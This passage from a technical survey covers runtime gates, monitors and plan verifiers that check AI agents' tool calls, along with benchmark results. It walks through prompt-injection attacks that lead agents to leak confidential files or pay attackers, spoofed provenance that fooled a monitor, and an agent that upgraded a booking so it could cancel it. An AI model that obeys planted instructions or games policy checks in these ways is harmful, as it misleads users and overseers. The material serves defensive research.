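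In the maze task, the first correction raised the probability of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.88. On the Game of 24, where the model combines numbers to make 24, the system reached 97.2% and used 38% fewer tokens than the model on its own, probably because it stopped unproductive reasoning early. The extraction step made mistakes in only 0.04% of maze states, but moves in a maze are easy to list, and extraction may be less reliable for vaguer facts.

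The largest improvement came from tasks in which an agent handles telecom support requests, where the agent's success rate rose from 32% to 88%. Checks based on the written policy alone raised it to 42%. The researchers then added rules based on recorded runs, which raised it to 71%. One of these rules required a data top-up of exactly 2 GB, where the policy had said at most 2 GB. Checking that the agent had made all the calls the request required raised the rate to 88%. Because the checkers mostly examined tool calls, which are already structured, the result is weak evidence about how well such checks work on free reasoning text.

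Corrections can also do harm when the checker is wrong. Bhat and colleagues model reasoning as a series of correct or incorrect steps. A checker changes both δ, the probability of going wrong after a correct step, and γ, the probability of recovering after an incorrect one. In their model, the long-run share of correct steps is γ / (γ + δ).

As an invented example, suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and its feedback fixes 60% of those it catches. It also interrupts 20% of correct steps, and one in five of these interruptions causes an error. For a weak reasoner with δ = γ = 0.1, the share of correct steps rises from 50% to 81%. For a strong one with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.3, it falls from 97% to 92%. A checker that helps a small model could therefore make a better model worse, unless it has very few false positives.

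More fundamentally, the checker can only judge what the model writes. Bhat and colleagues count a run as compliant if no rule ever returns false, so a model that never mentions a relevant fact can pass with a verdict of undetermined. A model can also write an acceptable reason and act on a different one. OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

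## Rules that check an agent's tool calls as it runs

An agent has to make a tool call to change anything. A gate checks that call without checking the agent's written reasoning.

### One call through a gate

A language model calls a tool by writing the call as text. Ordinary software called an agent framework, which contains the gate, reads the text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

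Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel booking RES123 and claims to have made it this morning, although it is 26 hours old. The model believes the customer and calls cancel_booking with that number. The following then happens:

1. The framework passes the call to the gate instead of the tool.
2. The gate looks up RES123 in the airline's records. It finds no flown flights, but a creation time 26 hours ago.
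3. The limit is 24 hours, so the gate rejects the call. The tool never runs and the booking stays as it was.
4. In place of the tool's result, the model receives a message that the booking is too old to cancel.
5. The model decides what to do next, such as explaining the refusal or offering to change the flight.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines such a gate as a function g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}. Several gates run in a fixed order, and the first rejection blocks the call. The gates never change the database or call a model, so the same call in the same state always gets the same verdict. However, if a gate crashes, the software allows the call. This prevents a bug from blocking legitimate work, but it gives up complete mediation, because any call that crashes the gate goes through unchecked.

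### AgentDojo and τ²-bench

Two benchmarks provide most of the evidence about gates. One of them, AgentDojo, tests prompt injection. An agent carries out tasks in four simulated settings: banking, travel, office work and workplace chat (Slack). In an attacked run, something the agent reads contains planted instructions with a different goal, such as paying the attacker. The benchmark separately records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Its developers have also published about 36,700 recorded runs.

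τ²-bench tests customer-service agents that must follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools that read and change a database. There are 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, as well as a telecom domain. The airline policy resembles the cancellation rule above but has exceptions, for example for business-class bookings and for flights that the airline itself cancelled. The airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it, whereas the retail tools enforce many of the rules themselves.

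An airline run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the customer any required facts. A run can therefore succeed even if the agent broke a rule along the way. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) audited 1,368 retail runs without a gate and found 17 in which the agent violated the policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity. The benchmark gave 13 of those 17 runs full marks.

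### Rules about the current call

The simplest rules use only the proposed call and perhaps the user's identity. They might refuse transfers above a certain amount or limit the agent to the tools its task needs. Progent defines the permitted calls by rules about tool names and arguments. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent also uses a solver to determine whether a change to the rules permits more calls or fewer. AgentSpec is another rule language for agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules as mostly about the current call, although some take account of earlier ones. Amazon's Cedar is a general language for access rules, with a formally verified evaluation algorithm. Its decisions depend on facts such as the user's identity and group and the resource's attributes.

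Such rules are fast and easy to read, but they miss harm that no single call reveals. Palumbo and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a document from an outside company. The document contains planted instructions, and after reading it the agent reads a confidential internal file and sends an email to an outside address. Each of these actions can be part of the agent's job, and the harm comes from combining them. A rule forbidding all email to outsiders would also stop the agent from sending them a summary of a public document.

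The STAC benchmark contains 483 recorded attacks of this kind, in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. Programmers can catch some of them by writing gates that remember earlier calls. Kekatos and colleagues object that each application then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse, so they propose a general language for rules about an agent's history.

### Rules with memory and time limits

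In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) write an airline rule that every call cancelling a booking must come after a call that confirmed no flight on that booking had been flown. The rule doesn't limit the age of the confirmation, so a flight could have departed since the agent checked. Before a tool runs, their monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the longer trace would break a rule. They also verify the agent's whole plan in advance, which the next section covers.

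Metric first-order temporal logic can express such a limit. Like the logic used for the water tank's shield, it has operators about time. "First-order" means that a formula can make a statement about every booking, and "metric" means that its operators can include time limits. ONCE[0,5] p, for example, means that p held at some point in the last five minutes. If unflown(b) records a lookup that found no flown flights on booking b, the rule is:

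```
G ∀b ( cancel(b) → ONCE[0,5] unflown(b) )
```

In words, whenever the agent cancels a booking, a lookup in the last five minutes must have found no flown flights on that booking. On a short invented trace with two bookings, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Minute | Event | Latest lookup for the same booking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unflown(A) | | |
| 2 | cancel(B) | None | Violation |
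| 3 | unflown(B) | | |
| 4 | cancel(B) | 1 minute ago | Allowed |
| 12 | cancel(A) | 12 minutes ago | Violation |
| 13 | unflown(A) | | |
| 14 | cancel(A) | 1 minute ago | Allowed |

At minute 2, the agent had looked up the wrong booking, and at minute 12, its lookup was too old. A gate would block both calls, and the agent could then look up the right booking and try again.

Kekatos and colleagues used an existing monitoring program, MonPoly, to check a rule of the same form. The rule allows an agent to export data only if somebody consented in the last 24 hours. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged a second export 48 hours after consent, and allowed a third 10 hours after a new consent. They wrote this trace themselves, so it shows that the rule language can express such rules, but it doesn't show how often agents break them.

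### Influence between events

FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and result is a node, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. When the model writes a message, FORGE adds an arrow from every message in the history the model received, because nobody can tell which ones affected it. This overestimates influence, so FORGE may block some legitimate actions.

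The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases, in which "H :- A, B" means that H holds if A and B both hold. Five rules are enough to catch the leak of the confidential file:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
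```

The second and fourth rules pass a label along the arrows for any number of steps. The outside document starts with the label Tainted and the internal file with HasSecret. Both may have influenced the email, so it receives both labels and FORGE blocks it. If the agent had sent the summary before opening the internal file, the email would have received only the Tainted label, and FORGE would have allowed it.

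Datalog always produces a single answer after a finite number of steps. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond. But Datalog has no built-in operators for time, so a five-minute limit requires extra bookkeeping.

FORGE's guarantee depends on intercepting every action the agent takes (complete mediation) and on a graph that includes every relevant influence. FORGE connects to the tool-calling functions of several agent frameworks and to two common libraries for web requests. If an agent's code opens a network connection in some other way, FORGE does not intercept it.

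Palumbo and colleagues tested two sets of rules on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In every row of the table below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
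| FORGE, information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow rules block any consequential call once the agent's context includes untrusted content, which makes many ordinary tasks impossible. The provenance rules instead depend on whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so the agent can email an address the user supplied even after reading untrusted content. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance rules as under the information-flow rules, but still about a quarter fewer than with no added defence.

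AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the harmful call. The success rate was at most 0.3% under either set of rules, excluding the attacks in which FORGE blocked all such calls. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check.

### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Writing rules for every application is a lot of work. Kekatos and colleagues tested how well five general ones would do. Each rule requires an approval before one kind of risky action:

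- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- paying or transferring money
- sending data out
- changing a setting or operating a device

They did not run any agents. They converted recorded runs into lists of events and replayed them through the rules:

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
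| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o. Across the 22 models with recorded runs, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of legitimate runs. For GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. Nobody re-executed the runs, so the study cannot show what the agent would have done after a block or how many legitimate tasks would have failed.

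These rules raise too many false alarms to be used to block calls automatically. In the banking tasks, where paying bills is the agent's job, they flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, then out of 10,000 runs the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the 9,900 other runs, so only about one alert in 42 would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues therefore suggest using the rules to select runs for people to review.

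The program classified calls as risky or as approvals by looking for words in the tools' names, which led to errors. For example, the word "ack" was meant to match acknowledgements, which counted as approvals, but it also matched "slack". Inviting a user to Slack therefore counted as an approval and turned off the rules for the rest of the run. Fixing this and similar errors raised the share of attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%.

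### Missing approvals and timestamps

The rules are supposed to distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. But none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, so the rules flag every risky action, just as a list of forbidden words would.

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. In STAC, the user sends further messages, but Kekatos and colleagues found permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. Neither benchmark records when each event happens, so neither can be used to test a rule such as the five-minute limit.

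Approvals are common where a user is present. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues consider a benchmark with both user approvals and labelled attacks the most valuable addition anyone could make.

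They also propose that every recorded event should have twelve fields:

- who did what: *actor*, *tool* and *action*
- what it affected: *object* and *recipient*
- where the data came from: *source* and *trust_domain*
- its authority and context: *approval_id* and *session_id*
- when it happened: *timestamp*
- what changed: *state_before* and *state_after*

Software can record most of these with little overhead when the agent calls a tool. But an approval field will stay empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything.

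### Provenance that an attacker can influence

The recorded runs contain some useful history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, it pays a supplier from the past transactions. In the other, it pays an account number that appears only in a planted email.

A rule can separate these cases by allowing transfers only to known payees, who already appear as a sender or recipient in the account data. This rule flagged 6 of 25 legitimate banking runs, compared with 11 when every unapproved transfer was flagged. It also flagged fewer successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but across all the models' recordings, the rule removed false alarms from 75 of 700 legitimate banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients helped less.

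The first version of the rule recognised known payees by the format of the text in the trace, which an attacker who can plant text can imitate. When the researchers planted text in that format, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. For email recipients, the figure was 99%.

To repair this, the researchers made the monitor trust a payee only if it came from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the tested attacks got past the repaired rule, and it flagged exactly as many attacks and legitimate runs as before. The two versions therefore give the same results in tests without an attacker, so a developer who measured only detection and false alarms would not have found the flaw. The repair doesn't help if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

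### How blocking a call can help an agent finish

Agents completed fewer tasks under stricter rules on AgentDojo, but gates have had the opposite effect on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. The model failed most runs, and in 78% of those failures the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

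With four gates added, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

A block can help because a forbidden change often ruins the task. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking, for example, may be unable to restore it. With a gate, the booking stays intact and the agent learns that something is wrong. If the customer wasn't entitled to a cancellation, leaving the booking alone may be all the task requires. Otherwise, the agent can still look for a permitted solution. In Althoubi's terms, the gate turns a silent failure into a clean one. When a simulated customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation, the agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16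 without them.

The quality of the gates varied a lot. To test them, Reddy and colleagues checked whether each blocked call appears in the benchmark's own correct solution, in which case the block was a mistake:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes must follow the policy | 42 | 2 |
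| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement. In a test that included a fifth gate, it was also the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was almost always wrong, and because it is deterministic, it will repeat the same mistakes.

A block also doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs. Gates did not help on eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many rules, and a bug in one gate blocked the agent's corrected calls.

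Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy but tested them only on the same 50 tasks. They also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well, or measure how much of the benefit came from the explanation the agent receives after a block.

Palumbo and colleagues' experiments on τ²-bench answer another doubt, which is whether gates still help stronger models. They wrote their own rules and ran each airline task four times per model:

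| Model | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |

Reddy and colleagues had found a similar improvement for GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but had not repeated the experiment. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. In those 33, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it was 84.8% both with and without FORGE, which is good evidence that the blocks caused the improvement. Only two of the 33 involved Gemini, so FORGE had little opportunity to help it. In retail, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, which fits Reddy and colleagues' finding that gates add little where the tools enforce the rules. Newer models are now available, and gates will presumably matter less for task success as models break the policy less often.

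### Fixed rules and model judges

Instead of writing rules, a developer can have a second language model judge each call. This is easy to set up, as He and colleagues note, but it provides no formal guarantee.

Fixed rules take little compute to run, and people can inspect them. If the rules rely only on trustworthy records, persuasive text can't change the result. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini had instructions not to leak confidential data but leaked it in all five trials after reading a planted message that claimed official authorisation. FORGE's rules prevented the leak every time. The same message might also mislead a judge that reads it. Judges also make mistakes without an attacker, as Suh and colleagues' learned gate did.

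The argument for judges is that many rules depend on what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues replayed their five rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records in which the harm is often in the content, such as private information or dangerous advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two.

In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a personal assistant may tell a manager when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. "Unavailable on Tuesday" and "at the doctor's on Tuesday" are both text in the same field of the same call, so FORGE has a language model check whether a reply gives reasons, and blocks it if so. They acknowledge that every reason the model misses is a breach of privacy, and they have not measured how often the model does so under attack.

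Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches in a system called ActGov. A language model answers narrow questions about a call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, by choosing from a fixed list. Fixed rules then determine from those answers whether the call is approved. Because the possible answers are finite, a solver can check before deployment that the rules satisfy stated safety requirements for every combination of answers. But this doesn't prove that the model's answers are correct, so an attacker who can cause a wrong answer may still get a harmful call approved.

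Many rules that seem fixed also depend on interpretation. One of FORGE's airline rules blocks checked bags that the customer did not request, so a program must work out from the conversation what the customer requested. By contrast, the airline's records settle the age of a booking and the status of its flights. Using a model to judge rules that depend only on such facts would add a source of error without any obvious benefit.

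None of these studies compares fixed rules with a model judge on the same tool calls. The closest comparison is in the AgentDojo results, where one defence had a model choose which tools to permit based on the user's request. Without an attack, the agent completed 73.4% of tasks under this defence and 62.5% under FORGE's provenance rules, but attacks succeeded about three times as often under this defence as under FORGE's rules.

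## Checking a whole plan or program before it runs

A gate can refuse a call, but it can't make the agent take a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it to confirm the result. If the agent must write out its whole plan first, a checker can follow every branch to its end and reject the plan if any branch writes a file without reading it back. The checker can also find branches where the agent would get stuck after an irreversible step.

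Erik Meijer makes the general argument for checking a whole program before it runs in *Guardians of the Agents*, a 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*. In his approach, as *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes it, the model writes a complete program before it reads any data, and a verifier analyses the program. Malicious text that the program reads later therefore cannot change which steps the program contains.

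### A plan as states and guarded transitions

In SOTERIA, He and colleagues have the agent write its plan in a small language before it acts on a request. A plan is a set of states. In each state, it makes at most one tool call and then moves to another state. Where there are several ways to continue, conditions called guards determine which one the plan takes. This plan, simplified from their example, is meant to cancel a booking:

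```
LOOKUP:       booking = get_booking(id)             → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since(booking.created)  → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24                        → DO_CANCEL
              if hours > 24                         → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id)                            → DONE
```

The plan ends at DONE or NOT_PERMITTED. It checks the booking's age but not whether the customer has already flown.

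SOTERIA translates the plan into a form that Dafny, an automatic program verifier, can analyse. Dafny tries to prove three conditions. In the formulas below, Σ(s) is all the information the verifier has about the plan's variables in state s, and g is the guard on the transition out of s.

- Tool contracts: every call meets the tool's precondition P, so Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
- Progress: the plan can reach every state, and at least one guard is true wherever it has a choice, so Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ).
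- Policy compliance: every path through the plan obeys every rule.

The example meets the progress condition because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the first guard were "hours < 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.

The plan fails on policy compliance. The rule from the previous section allows a cancellation only after a call has confirmed that the same booking has no flown flights. To test this, the verifier adds a log of calls to its model of the plan and examines the log at each end state. The rule holds on the path to NOT_PERMITTED because the log contains no cancellation. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so Dafny reports an error and SOTERIA rejects the plan before any tool runs.

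The planner receives a message identifying the broken rule and can retry up to eight times. The new plan must include the missing call and cancel only if that call finds no flown flights.

The proof relies on accurate descriptions of the tools. If the tool that checks whether any flights have been flown misses one, a verified plan can still cancel the booking. Plans also can't return to an earlier state, which keeps the number of paths finite.

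Long plans are hard for planners to get right, so SOTERIA keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier uses the sub-plan's contract instead of checking its steps again. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with this library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

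### When the agent departs from its plan

The guarantees from verifying a plan hold only if the agent follows it. By default, SOTERIA shows the agent the remaining steps as a flowchart but lets it call other tools, so a monitor like the gates in the previous section checks each call against the rules used to verify the plan. If the agent tries to cancel before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call, and the agent can find the missing step in the flowchart. If no plan has passed verification by the last attempt, SOTERIA uses the best one available, and the monitor still checks each call.

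A strict mode allows only the calls that the plan permits in its current state. This suits high-stakes work, but it also blocks harmless requests. If a customer who is cancelling one booking asks about another, the strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

### What SOTERIA's results measure

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks. These were the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve longer procedures with files and documents. They compared it with an agent without a checker, a model judge called NeMo Guardrails, and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

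Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. SOTERIA reached 100% with every model on every benchmark, while none of the alternatives exceeded 93%. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. On this measure, SOTERIA beat the best alternative by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points. The table shows the models with the smallest and the largest gain on each benchmark:

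| Tasks and model | Completed, no checker | Success, no checker | Success, best alternative | Success, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
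| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |

The monitor enforces the same rules that define conformance, which helps explain the 100%. Without the monitor, conformance on the airline tasks was 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash, even with verified plans and sub-plans. The agents were free to depart from their plans and evidently often did.

Conformance also depends on how well the formal rules express the policy. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Some rules seem stricter than the policy. For example, an agent breaks one rule if it doesn't call the designated checking tool, even if it has read the booking's flights and correctly concluded that none has been flown.

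Other rules may be too lenient. In one run without a checker, the agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But as written, their cancellation rules appear to allow it if the agent looks up the booking again after the upgrade and confirms that no flight has been flown.

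The gains in success come from both better guidance and preventing violations. In retail, Opus 4.6 without a checker made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that specified its next step, it always made the change. Most of that improvement comes from better guidance. For Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, the monitor mattered more. The agent completed 62% of tasks with or without the monitor, but without it, the agent broke a rule in completing 24% of tasks.

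Some of the gains are also uncertain. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. If violations are ignored, both Claude models completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with SOTERIA than without a checker (18.6% versus 30.2% for Opus 4.6).

These repeated runs also allow a rough comparison of fixed rules with a model judge on the same tasks. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, averaged 48.0% success and 91.2% conformance, while the model judge averaged 37.6% and 74.0%. The measure favours AgentSpec because it enforced a translation of the rules used for scoring.

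SOTERIA makes a new plan after each message from the customer, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from 32 cents to about 80. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

SOTERIA's rules mostly concern which calls an agent makes and in what order. Other designs check where data can go. Information-flow control gives each value a confidentiality label for how secret it is and an integrity label for how far its source can be trusted.

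When a program combines two values, the result gets the higher secrecy and the lower trust. For labels that form a simple scale, this operation, called a join, is:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

Suppose the airline's agent writes a summary from a passenger's passport record and a letter that somebody has emailed to the airline:

| Value | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
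| Passport record | Private | Trusted |
| Emailed letter | Public | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Private | Untrusted |

Each tool has limits on how secret and how untrustworthy its input data may be. A tool that posts messages on a public website accepts only public data, so the checker blocks the agent from posting the summary. A refund tool that requires trusted data can't take the refund amount from the summary either. But the agent can save the summary in a private file that accepts untrusted text.

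The letter remains untrusted after a language model rewrites it. Otherwise, an attacker's text could lose its untrusted label by passing through a model.

Labels also have to cover decisions. Suppose a plan cancels booking RES123 if the letter mentions an illness. The booking number came from the user, so it is trusted, but whoever wrote the letter decides whether the cancellation happens. The checker therefore treats everything inside the "if" as untrusted.

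FORGE's Tainted and HasSecret labels work similarly, but FORGE assigns them as the agent runs. With a complete plan, a checker can calculate the labels before the plan runs if it knows the labels of each tool's output.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models to keep untrusted text out of the planning. One model receives the user's request and writes a program. The other processes emails, web pages and other tool results, but it can't call tools or change the program. For instance, the program might use the second model to find the account number in an invoice and then pass that number to a payment tool, without the first model receiving the invoice.

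An attacker who can't change the program may still choose the values it uses. As Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, an invoice with the attacker's account number works without planted instructions, because the user asked for the invoice to be paid. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about what it accepts. These policies can express more detailed conditions than labels, but the protection depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

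The policies can prevent CaMeL from completing many legitimate tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. It completed 13 to 17 tasks without the policies and only 4 to 6 with them. CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in each setting even without the policies, so these tests can't show whether the policies improve security.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own design, uses a planning language small enough for a program to check every flow of data before execution. A plan can contain six kinds of step:

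- retrieve a stored result
- call a tool
- ask an isolated model to interpret text
- show something to the user
- choose between two branches
- repeat steps for each item in a list

The arguments of a step can only be fixed values, earlier results or parts of them. The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so the text of the plan reveals everything a step depends on. The checker goes through the plan in order and assigns the labels. For a request to pay an invoice, it might find:

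```
invoice = read_email("Acme invoice")       untrusted
account = model extracts account number    untrusted
pay(account, 200)                          requires trusted data: reject
```

The $200 amount came from the user, but the account number came from the email, and one untrusted argument is enough to reject the plan. SPA then ends the request without asking for a better plan, because Girrens and Wang want to prevent an attacker from using repeated attempts to shape a plan until the checker accepts it. SOTERIA instead sends errors back to its planner.

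The labels also persist between requests. If the agent saves details from the invoice on Monday and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay, the planner receives only a description of what the agent saved, not the account number. The account number still has its untrusted label, so Tuesday's plan fails the same check.

With SPA's label checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version that the researchers extended to several requests in a row. But the checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original version and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended one. FORGE's information-flow rules had similarly poor results on AgentDojo.

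Better planning won't solve most of this problem. Many useful tasks require an agent to act on outside information, and a label doesn't show whether an invoice is genuine or forged. The airline could have a person confirm the account number and then mark it as trusted, but that person would then be making the decision.

### Types that limit what a program can do

Compilers for typed languages already analyse programs before they run. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues use the Scala compiler to check code that an agent writes instead of making individual tool calls.

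A capability is a value that a program must hold to perform a given kind of effect. For example, a program might need a file object to write to that file. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function that uses none is called pure. It can calculate a result but can't write to a file, send a message or print anything.

Odersky and colleagues put secret data in a wrapper called Classified. An agent can only work on the contents through an operation called map, which accepts only pure functions:

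```
val passport: Classified[String] = readClassified("passport.txt")

passport.map(p => p.take(2))              // accepted
passport.map(p => { file.write(p); p })   // rejected
```

The first function extracts the first two characters of the passport number, and the result stays in the wrapper. The second writes the number to a file, so its type is `String ->{file} String`. The compiler rejects it because `map` requires a function of type `String -> String`, with no capabilities. This check doesn't depend on what the agent intended or which passport number the program would have read.

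The compiler also prevents a program from keeping a capability for later. If a block of code has temporary access to a folder, it can return text from a file in the folder, but not a function that would read the file after the block ends. A "safe mode" excludes language features that could hide which capabilities a program uses.

Agents can still work with secret data. They can send it to a trusted local model, whose answer stays in the wrapper. If an agent prints a secret value, the user sees the real text, but the agent receives only a placeholder.

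Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were each tested in 131 trials. In 120 of them, the agent had an ordinary task and encountered planted instructions to reveal secrets. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a false pretext. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

Writing Scala did not make the agents much less capable. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming tasks, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7% with Scala.

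The guarantee covers only data that somebody has marked as secret, and it doesn't extend to what an external program does once the agent has permission to start it. It also doesn't prevent information from leaking through timing, for example if a calculation takes longer for some secrets than for others.

Like tool schemas, these types don't automatically include business rules. The airline would have to put its 24-hour limit in the tool, in a gate or in a more detailed type.

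Zhou and colleagues use Haskell, in which a program's type shows what kinds of effects it can have. In one of their examples, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. They define a type of program called BibIO, which can search DBLP, fetch entries and add them to the file, and they require the agent's code to have that type:

```
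do hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   appendToBibFile bib                     -- accepted

writeFile "refs.bib" "An invented entry"   -- rejected
```

The standard writeFile function belongs to IO, a type that permits any input or output, so the compiler won't accept it in a BibIO program. The agent also can't pass an invented entry to appendToBibFile, because that function accepts only "trusted" entries, which the agent's code can get only from dblpFetchBib.

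In 100 bibliography tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, none of the 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got at least one of these wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The types ensure the entries come from DBLP, but the agent can still choose papers irrelevant to the topic.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The main objection to planning first is that an agent often has to read something before it can determine what to do. A customer might write, "Please make the changes in the attached letter." The plan can include branches for the changes the planner expects, with an isolated model to identify which of them the customer wants. But if the customer wants a change the planner didn't expect, the plan has no step for it. SOTERIA writes a new plan after each message, which helps if the customer explains the request in a later message,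 but not if the agent finds it in the letter halfway through a plan.

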